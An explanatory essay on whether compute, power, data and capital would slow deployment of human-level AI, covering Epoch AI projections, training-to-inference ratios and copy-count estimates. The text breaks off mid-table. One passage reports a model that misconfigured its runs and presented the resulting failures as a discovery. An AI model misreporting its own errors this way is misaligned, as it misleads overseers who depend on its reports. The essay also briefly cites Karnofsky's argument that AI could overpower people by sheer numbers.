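# Do compute and capital limit how quickly human-level AI can be deployed?

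## The claim and the quantities needed to test it

A human-level AI model is one that can do, on its own, the work a skilled professional does at a computer. AI companies train their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that draw as much power as small cities, and then run the finished models on similar chips. Deployment means putting a trained model to work, either inside the company that developed it or for outside users. Forecasters disagree about how soon wide deployment could follow the first human-level model, and much of the disagreement is about the supply of compute and capital.

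Some forecasters expect that neither compute (computing power, measured in operations, chips or electrical capacity) nor capital would delay the deployment of human-level AI for long. They reason that a developer needs an enormous stock of chips to train a human-level model and can use those chips to run the model once training ends. If the model's work costs less than a person's, they expect that the developer will want more chips, that manufacturers and builders can supply them quickly, and that investors will provide the money.

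Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. A developer can obtain the compute and data to train a human-level model.
2. The hardware that trains the model can run many copies of it.
3. A copy's work costs less than a person's.
4. Suppliers can add chips, buildings and electrical power quickly.
5. Investors will pay for the expansion.

The conclusion is that compute and capital would cause little delay between the first human-level model and wide deployment.

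Some of these premises matter more than others. The conclusion concerns what happens after a human-level model exists, so someone must already have found the compute to train it. The size of that training run still matters because it determines how much hardware the developer has when the model is ready. A company that wants the model only for its own research might need only that hardware. To spread the model through the world economy, it would also need low running costs, fast construction and willing investors, and lacking any one of these could cause a long delay.

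"Little delay" also has to be measured against something, and the time needed to build a data center is a useful reference. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of findings from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Deployment on chips already in place can avoid that wait, but if deployment requires several rounds of building, one after another, the delay is no longer little. The claim covers only delays caused by compute and capital, so it could still be true if regulation, safety testing or the slow reorganisation of firms left chips idle for years.

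### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. Chips run the model on a huge body of text and other data, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. In later stages the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to success. A training run takes about the same compute whether the model later serves a thousand users or a billion.

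Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and every token requires more computation. Other things equal, twice as much work therefore takes twice the hardware.

The useful unit of that work is the AI worker, the amount of running AI that gets as much done as one full-time person on tasks the AI can do. One copy of the model could amount to several AI workers, because it can run around the clock and work faster than a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its reference page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

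Training and inference compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending to research and training. Anthropic is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. A lab that uses most of its compute for research and training could substantially increase its inference capacity without buying more, but this would slow work on its next model.

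### Operations, chips, gigawatts and dollars

Reports on the AI build-out switch among four measures. The most basic is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers; FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Because chips differ widely in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion, is about 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's newer GB200 is 2.53.

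Gigawatts measure a site's electrical capacity, and dollars measure its cost. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest AI data centre until SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee overtook it. Epoch AI estimates the New Carlisle site at roughly 700,000 H100e, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion in capital costs. Dividing these figures gives the conversion rates below.

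| Measure | New Carlisle | Per gigawatt | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 700,000 H100e | 640,000 H100e | 1 |
| Electrical capacity | 1.1 GW | 1 GW | 1.6 kW |
| Capital cost | $35 billion | $32 billion | $50,000 |
| Rated speed (FLOP/s) | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row connects hardware to training. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 model as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. New Carlisle would perform that many operations in about four days at its full rated speed. Real runs fall well short of rated speed. At a third of it, the run would take 12 to 13 days.

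One gigawatt does not always correspond to 640,000 H100e, because newer chips do more computation per watt. From Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of Trainium2 chips comes to about 750,000 H100e and a gigawatt of GB200s to about 1.2 million. Both numbers count only the computing equipment's power. Some published figures cover the whole facility, including cooling, and Epoch AI allows for a total of 1.1 to 1.7 times the equipment's share. Such ambiguities are why Epoch AI gives a range in its estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Starting from the company's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts, it estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

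Dollar figures also come in two kinds, capital expenditure and rent. The $50,000 per H100e at New Carlisle is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Frontier labs mostly pay rent. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic paid $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024, or about $17,000 for a year of continuous use. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned around 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, so most of the capital comes from them or their lenders.

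The H100e measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed, but inference speed also depends on how fast the chip can access memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an estimate that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Counts in H100e can therefore understate how quickly the capacity to run AI workers is growing.

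### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace at a given moment, so that more of the others would not help. Suppose a company has chips on order worth 900,000 H100e, sites with 1 gigawatt of power, and $40 billion to spend on everything. At New Carlisle's rates, the power supports 640,000 H100e and the money 800,000. The company can run only the smallest of the three numbers:

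capacity = min(900,000; 640,000; 800,000) = 640,000 H100e

Power is the binding constraint, and 260,000 H100e of chips would sit unused in a warehouse. If the company found another half a gigawatt, its sites could take about 950,000 H100e, but it would run out of money at 800,000. The 50% increase in power would raise capacity by only a quarter, because finance would become the binding constraint.

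Evidence that one input is plentiful does little to show that deployment can be fast unless the other inputs are plentiful too. A widely reported shortage may also be a poor guide to what will be scarce a year later, because firms work hardest to relieve shortages.

### Three scales of deployment

"Wide deployment" could mean several things, and the compute they call for differs by factors of hundreds or thousands.

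Automating research inside a lab is the smallest undertaking that would still matter a great deal, and OpenAI is already trying to do it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that OpenAI's research staff were by then using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

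A much larger step would be to add tens of millions of AI workers to the economy, roughly the workforce of a large European country. An even larger step would be for AI to do a big share of the world's computer-based work, which hundreds of millions of people do now.

We can see what separates these cases by assuming that one AI worker requires exactly one H100e. The real ratio could be far from one and has to be estimated separately.

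| Deployment | AI workers assumed | Electrical capacity | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside one lab | 100,000 | 0.16 GW | $5 billion |
| Tens of millions of AI workers | 30 million | 47 GW | $1.5 trillion |
| A large share of computer-based work | 500 million | 790 GW | $25 trillion |

On that assumption, 100,000 AI researchers would occupy about 6% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, although their experiments would also need chips, perhaps many more than running the researchers themselves. Thirty million AI workers would need more than twice the computing capacity Nvidia had sold by then, which Epoch AI estimates at over 13 million H100e. Five hundred million would draw more electricity than the United States uses on average. If an AI worker needed only a tenth of an H100e, every figure for power and cost would fall tenfold, but the largest deployment would still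 cost $2.5 trillion. It is quite possible, then, that the argument holds for a lab's own research but not for office work worldwide.

### How close models are to human level

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Models are very strong on self-contained tasks with answers that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. This growth rate is more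 certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can take over three or four days of an employee's work. METR warns that its tasks suit a newcomer with no background knowledge, such as a freelance contractor, and that most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no program can score. Its November update included some of this messier work. Staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains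 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Epoch AI tested models on its own daily work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning, and graded the output by the standards it applies to staff. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

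A task scored at 82% is still a failed task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an earlier round, explains that a manager would reject or revise such work, and a person must find and repair each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output tokens so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models under test. A model that needs this kind of supervision does not replace the person supervising it. Once a model passes the threshold, however, it can take over some of the work. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step.

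Data from inside the labs show the same unevenness. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, and failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software. Those numbers suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours on real work, far below METR's 27 hours. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a benchmark extrapolation of 26.7 hours at that success rate with company data, and found it was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Naam's benchmark number is reconstructed from other test scores, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own warnings.

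Researchers call this pattern jaggedness. Part of the explanation lies in training: reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and works poorly where success is vague or slow to appear. Part of it lies in the human yardstick. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose scoring a model on each task by its distance from the human average:

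z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

By this measure, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 on a mathematics competition, in roughly the top 3% of expert entrants, and −1.02 on visual puzzles, in about the bottom 16% of people. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored +2.29 on the mathematics competition and +0.47 on the visual puzzles. The puzzle score rose above the human average, while the mathematics score barely changed. Whether either model was "human-level" depends on the task and on whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert.

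The argument's "first human-level model" is therefore a simplification. Models will probably reach human level at one kind of work after another, as they already have at making Epoch AI's basic charts, and demand for inference will rise each time. That gives suppliers and investors more time to prepare than a sudden arrival would. It also means ordinary customers will already be using many of the chips when a model masters the hardest work.

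## Whether the compute and data to train a human-level model can be obtained

Nobody has trained a human-level model, so nobody knows how much compute that takes. Forecasters have tried to estimate the amount from the computation that brains perform and from the progress of existing models.

### Estimates from brains and from current models

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known brain-based estimates in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's central guess was that a brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so growing into a competent adult takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would need roughly that much training compute. At the high end, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about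 10⁴¹ FLOP. Training might take that much computation if developers had to repeat evolution's search.

Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes. For these, Cotra assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and used experience from machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. The result depends heavily on what Cotra called the horizon length, which is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once. If every lesson took a month instead of a second, the same number of lessons would require over two million times as much compute.

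The lowest estimate, the human lifetime figure, has already proved too low. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, which is 20 times that figure, and Grok 4 took 500 times that figure. Neither is a human-level model, so current methods must learn far less efficiently than people do.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) builds on Cotra's work to model how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. Davidson's central guess was that full automation would require a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. Even if algorithms had become a thousand times more efficient, the run would still need 10³³ FLOP, thousands of times more than anyone expects to be feasible by 2030. If the central guess is right, training compute could be the binding constraint for many years. But the guess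 is a weak basis for that conclusion, because a different horizon length changes it by several orders of magnitude. A footnote in a later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), describes the results of such estimates as highly variable.

The alternative is to extend the trend in existing models. If METR's 27-hour time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in roughly ten months and a working year in under two years. This method gives a date but not the amount of compute needed, because compute, algorithms and training data have all improved together. According to Epoch AI, training compute accounts for less than half of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI also acknowledges that scaling trends cannot predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task. Benchmarks leave out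 some of the hardest things people do, and models had made too little progress on some tasks to establish a trend.

It is easier to estimate how large a training run developers could carry out.

### Four limits on a training run in 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of fourfold growth would raise that to 2 × 10²⁹.

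For each of four inputs, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030, estimated the share that one developer could devote to a single training run, and converted that share into a limit on the run's total operations. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months. It used probability distributions for most quantities and let related ones rise and fall together, reasoning that investors who pay for many more chips will probably pay for more power too. The lowest of the four limits determines how large a run is feasible.

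The calculation for power shows how this works. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

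It projected a supply of 30 gigawatts for AI in US data centres. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts, which is enough.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
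| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Power is the input most likely to run short, followed by chips. The estimate is uncertain because the low end of the range for power allows only a tenth as much compute.

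The power estimate assumes that a training run can be spread over several sites. The distance between them is a minor obstacle because they need to exchange results only once per batch of training text. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km fibre loop linking data centres across the United States. A signal takes 110 milliseconds to travel round the loop twice, so a 300-day run could include about 240 million exchanges.

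The assumption that runs will become three times as long is weaker. Epoch AI itself noted a year later that frontier training seemed to have settled at around two months. A developer that trains for too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Without the longer runs, the same calculation gives 17 gigawatts instead of 6, about twice what the best-supplied company would have in the central projection.

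### The latency limit

A developer could buy more power, chips and data, but could not remove latency this way, because it comes from the order in which training steps have to happen.

Training proceeds in steps, with one batch of text and one update of the parameters in each. Many chips can share the work within a batch, but they cannot begin the next batch early, because it needs the updated parameters. Inside each batch there is another sequence. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. A run therefore takes at least

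time = (D ÷ B) × L × t

where D is the number of tokens in the training data, B the number in each batch, L the number of layers, and t the shortest time in which the hardware can get through one layer for one batch. Extra chips do not shorten t once communication delays dominate it. In the standard design, a layer involves four matrix multiplications one after another on the way forward, and Epoch AI counts four more on the way back. On the Nvidia hardware that Epoch AI examined, each takes at least 4.5 microseconds to carry out, plus 9.2 microseconds to share the results among the eight chips of a server. Eight times 13.7 gives 110 microseconds per layer.

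Larger models have more layers and need more data, both of which increase the minimum training time. Epoch AI rounded t up to 120 microseconds, assumed batches of 60 million tokens, and found that the largest model anyone could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. It would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or 233 million batches, so each batch could take only a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers. Training it would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

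Very large models need many servers working together on each layer, and messages between servers raise t to about 400 microseconds. With batches of the same size, that lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would raise the limit by reducing the number of steps, but only up to a point. Training uses each batch to estimate how the parameters should change, and once that estimate is accurate, more text adds little. Epoch AI thinks the useful batch size probably grows with the model, and it bases the range in the table on this. Even the low end of that range is 15 times the compute of the training run it expects by 2030.

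### The largest runs so far

Grok 4, released in July 2025, still has the largest known training run, but labs disclose little about their training, and some 2026 models may have used more compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times larger than Grok 4's. If training compute grows fourfold a year, runs will reach that size in late 2029, a little over four years after Grok 4's release. Based on public information, the 2024 projection is therefore still on schedule.

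Existing hardware could already support a much larger training run than Grok 4's. At a third of its rated speed, Amazon's New Carlisle site would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, over 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 18 such sites for the same nine months. Together, they would have nearly as much computing capacity as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and at New Carlisle's prices they would cost $630 billion. Cheaper and faster chips should reduce that cost.

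*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, projects a slightly lower figure of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, a thousand times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. The projection extends a trend of four- to fivefold annual growth. Epoch AI estimates that the necessary cluster would cost about $200 billion and finds no technical obstacle that would clearly stop the trend before 2030. It considers the greatest uncertainty to be whether investors will keep paying.

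However, the trend cannot continue much longer than that. Epoch AI estimates that a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was under way, and that this capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year. If runs grow four- to fivefold a year, one run would use all of that capacity within five to seven years. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for now because they started from a small share of it. If human-level AI needed 10³¹ FLOP or more, training would have to wait for more chips to be produced.

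### The data limit

A larger model also needs more training text. A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, a developer gets the best result for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are gone. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion for text that others have already collected, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data included. By the Chinchilla rule, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters:

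6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is less than half of the run that Epoch AI considered feasible on other grounds, and it assumes that all the text is worth using. FineWeb, a public training set, contains about 15% of the text collected for it.

The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate they would pass 100 trillion tokens in two years and 500 trillion in three and a half. Many developers use up text faster still by deliberately training on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. Epoch AI thought it plausible that public text would run out before 2027.

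Images and video are one way to get more data. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It converted each image or second of video to about 22 tokens, for a total of some 400 trillion. The conversion rate is a rough guess, with a plausible range from 2 to 290 tokens. It is also unclear how much a model learns about law or accounting from video.

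Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, is probably more important. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, test them, and train the next model on those that pass. Epoch AI estimated that replacing natural text entirely with synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed, though it called the estimate very speculative. Letting an existing model reason step by step takes about ten times as much compute per answer and yields answers as good as those of a model with ten times the training. Generating a full training set this way would take about as much compute as training the new model on it. When compute is growing fourfold a year, doubling the requirement causes a delay of six months. Models trained on their own output can also get worse, particularly if the checks let mistakes through.

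Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs even less human-written data. Epoch AI gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions and generated trillions of tokens while practising on them. This has changed the data limit considerably, because a developer short of text can use its compute to have a model practise instead, as long as it has enough problems worth practising on.

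Labs now buy such problems in the form of training environments. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of an online shop or an accounting program, with a list of tasks and a way of scoring the result. Prices are mostly private, but The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is about 3% of the cost of the New Carlisle site, so money is unlikely to limit the supply.

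Some of the progress from reinforcement learning may be hard to repeat. Labs first used a small share of their compute for it and could increase that share very quickly. A comment in the forum discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that by Grok 4, reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. After that, the compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. The commenter estimated that if the boost stopped there, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

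### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Outsiders could only guess whether pretraining itself was still improving until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki proposed the measure as a shared basis for deciding how fast labs should proceed, but the results are also relevant to how much compute and data a given level of ability requires.

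The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. The model reads a text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(next token)

OpenAI measured its models' loss, where lower means better prediction, on code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Those losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce important new results in mathematics. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026)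 that an unreleased model had reached 0.732.

Most of the improvement in pretraining loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives the range from METR, where Cotra now works, as four to ten times.

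This is surprising because returns to scale in pretraining normally diminish. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute, predict that each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. Steady growth in compute should therefore bring ever smaller reductions. For the loss to fall several times faster, OpenAI must have increased its compute suddenly, found much more efficient methods, or both. The published chart doesn't show which, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training FLOP.

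The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused compute all at once. This would fit the observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's record also fits. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR found a less distinct acceleration there, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep decline will end once it has done so.

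Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732, a model would reach that range in about two and a half to four months at the recent rate, but in roughly one and a half to two and a half years at the old rate. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss, so neither this range nor Cotra's brain estimates establish a threshold for human-level AI.

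Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's nor METR's index of capabilities shows a break in trend at the point where loss began to fall faster. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. Mowshowitz raises two concerns about the loss measurements, the small amount of test data and a possible problem with comparing models that divide text into tokens differently, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

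Better training after the pretraining stage also makes a given base model more useful. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) compares reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose about 52% as fast as for the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of closed frontier models, roughly half of recent progress would have happened without better pretraining.

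The compute needed to train a human-level model falls as pretraining and post-training methods improve. If training one would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with current methods, a tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce that to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which two sites like New Carlisle could perform in nine months. More efficient methods can also reduce the amount of data needed, because the model learns more from each token.

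If a lab could train a human-level model on a much smaller cluster, it might also have fewer chips to run copies on. More efficient training therefore supports the first premise but weakens the second. The weakening is probably modest, because labs have generally used better algorithms to train stronger models on larger clusters, and they would still own those clusters.

### Skills without checkable answers

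The evidence so far is strongest for tasks that a computer can score, so a sceptic can accept all of it and still doubt that anyone can soon buy the data for a human-level model. Much professional skill lies in decisions whose quality is slow or difficult to judge, such as whether to hire someone, which research question to pursue, or how to keep a client through a bad year. People who make these decisions well rarely write down how they do it. A lab can pay them to explain their reasoning, but it may still have to wait years to see how a decision turned out.

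This is Cotra's horizon length again. If a task takes a model ten hours and the developer waits for the outcome before each update, nine months allow only about 650 updates, compared with hundreds of millions in pretraining. The developer can help a good deal by having many copies attempt different tasks at once and learning from each as it finishes, but this doesn't shorten the wait for real-world feedback that takes a year to arrive.

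Some evidence suggests that recent gains are concentrated where labs have directed their training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up around the time labs introduced reasoning models and much more reinforcement learning. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because labs had not been training for such conditions. WeirdML is still a programming test with a numerical score, so the gains might transfer even less to management or research judgement. However, WeirdML scores kept rising at their earlier rate.

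The reply is that a task without a definite answer can still be scored usefully. Reviewing a research paper is easier than writing one, and Epoch AI argues that models able to judge such work could select good examples for training, much as software tests do for code. Labs are already moving in this direction. *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview about the company's post-training work, covers the shift from verifiable rewards to messier measures of usefulness to the user. As more people use AI agents at work, their corrections and complaints supply some of the feedback that was missing from the web.

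How well this works depends on whether a model's judgement is good enough to train on. A judge that cannot tell a promising research plan from a merely plausible one will reward the plausible one, and more compute will only make the model better at producing what the judge rewards. Epoch AI's trials of models on its own work are a bad sign, because the models preferred their own output to better work by people. The objection is therefore strong for the hardest parts of professional work, but much weaker for programming, mathematics and routine analysis.

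If a lack of data delayed the last few skills by two years, and installed computing capacity kept growing 2.3-fold a year, there would be about five times as much hardware to run the model once it was trained.

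## Why the hardware that trains a model can run many copies of it

The argument's second premise is that the chips used to train a human-level model could run many copies of it. This depends only on how much computation the model needs to learn from a token and how much it needs to write one.

### The ratio of training to running

When a language model predicts a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. Training uses the same forward pass, then adds a backward pass that calculates how to change the parameters and takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a training set of D tokens.

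Dividing the cost of training by the cost of writing one token gives the amount of text that the same compute could produce:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

If training lasted T seconds, the hardware can write 3D/T tokens per second. If each copy works at r tokens per second, then

copies = 3D ÷ (r × T)

The number of parameters cancels out when calculating how many copies the training hardware can run. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing power to run, but its developer also needed ten times the hardware to train it on the same text in the same time. The number of copies is large because training sets are enormous. At ten tokens per second, one copy would need about 32,000 years to write ten trillion tokens, and a training cluster has to process that much text in a few months.

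Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to GPT-4 in 2023. Davidson assumed a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which means the hardware performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would produce a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters trained on 10¹³ tokens. Each new token would then take 10¹² operations:

3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 3 million tokens per second

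At ten tokens per second each, that is 300,000 copies. Using Epoch AI's lower estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, reduces the number only to about 250,000, because under the Chinchilla rule a smaller training run also means a smaller model. Ten tokens per second is about twice as fast as people read, and Davidson meant it as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. These copies are not equivalent to AI workers, because GPT-4 could not do a professional's job at any speed.

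Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute trains a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. The number of copies it can run then rises tenfold, as long as the training run takes the same time. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each use a hundred times the training compute of the model before, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Cotra and Piper similarly write in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a lab whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, which for a lab of 300 people would also be 30 million.

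OpenAI did not develop GPT-5 in the way Davidson assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, the final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI had found better methods for the later stages of training. Epoch AI adds that the whole project, including experiments, probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 did. A lab can therefore have more hardware for running copies than the size of its final training run suggests.

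### Karnofsky's estimate

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) estimates a much larger number. Whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times Google's workforce, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI no cleverer than people could be dangerous by outnumbering them. If the copies earned money and their owner spent it on more hardware, Karnofsky thought their number could soon reach billions.

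The calculation is in a footnote. It assumes 10³⁰ FLOP to train the model and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run one copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

Training compute on that scale could run one copy for 300 million years or 300 million copies for one year. The second option needs enough hardware to complete the training run in a year. The result is about a thousand times Davidson's because three inputs differ.

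| | Davidson, GPT-4 | Karnofsky, first human-level model | Effect on the number of copies |
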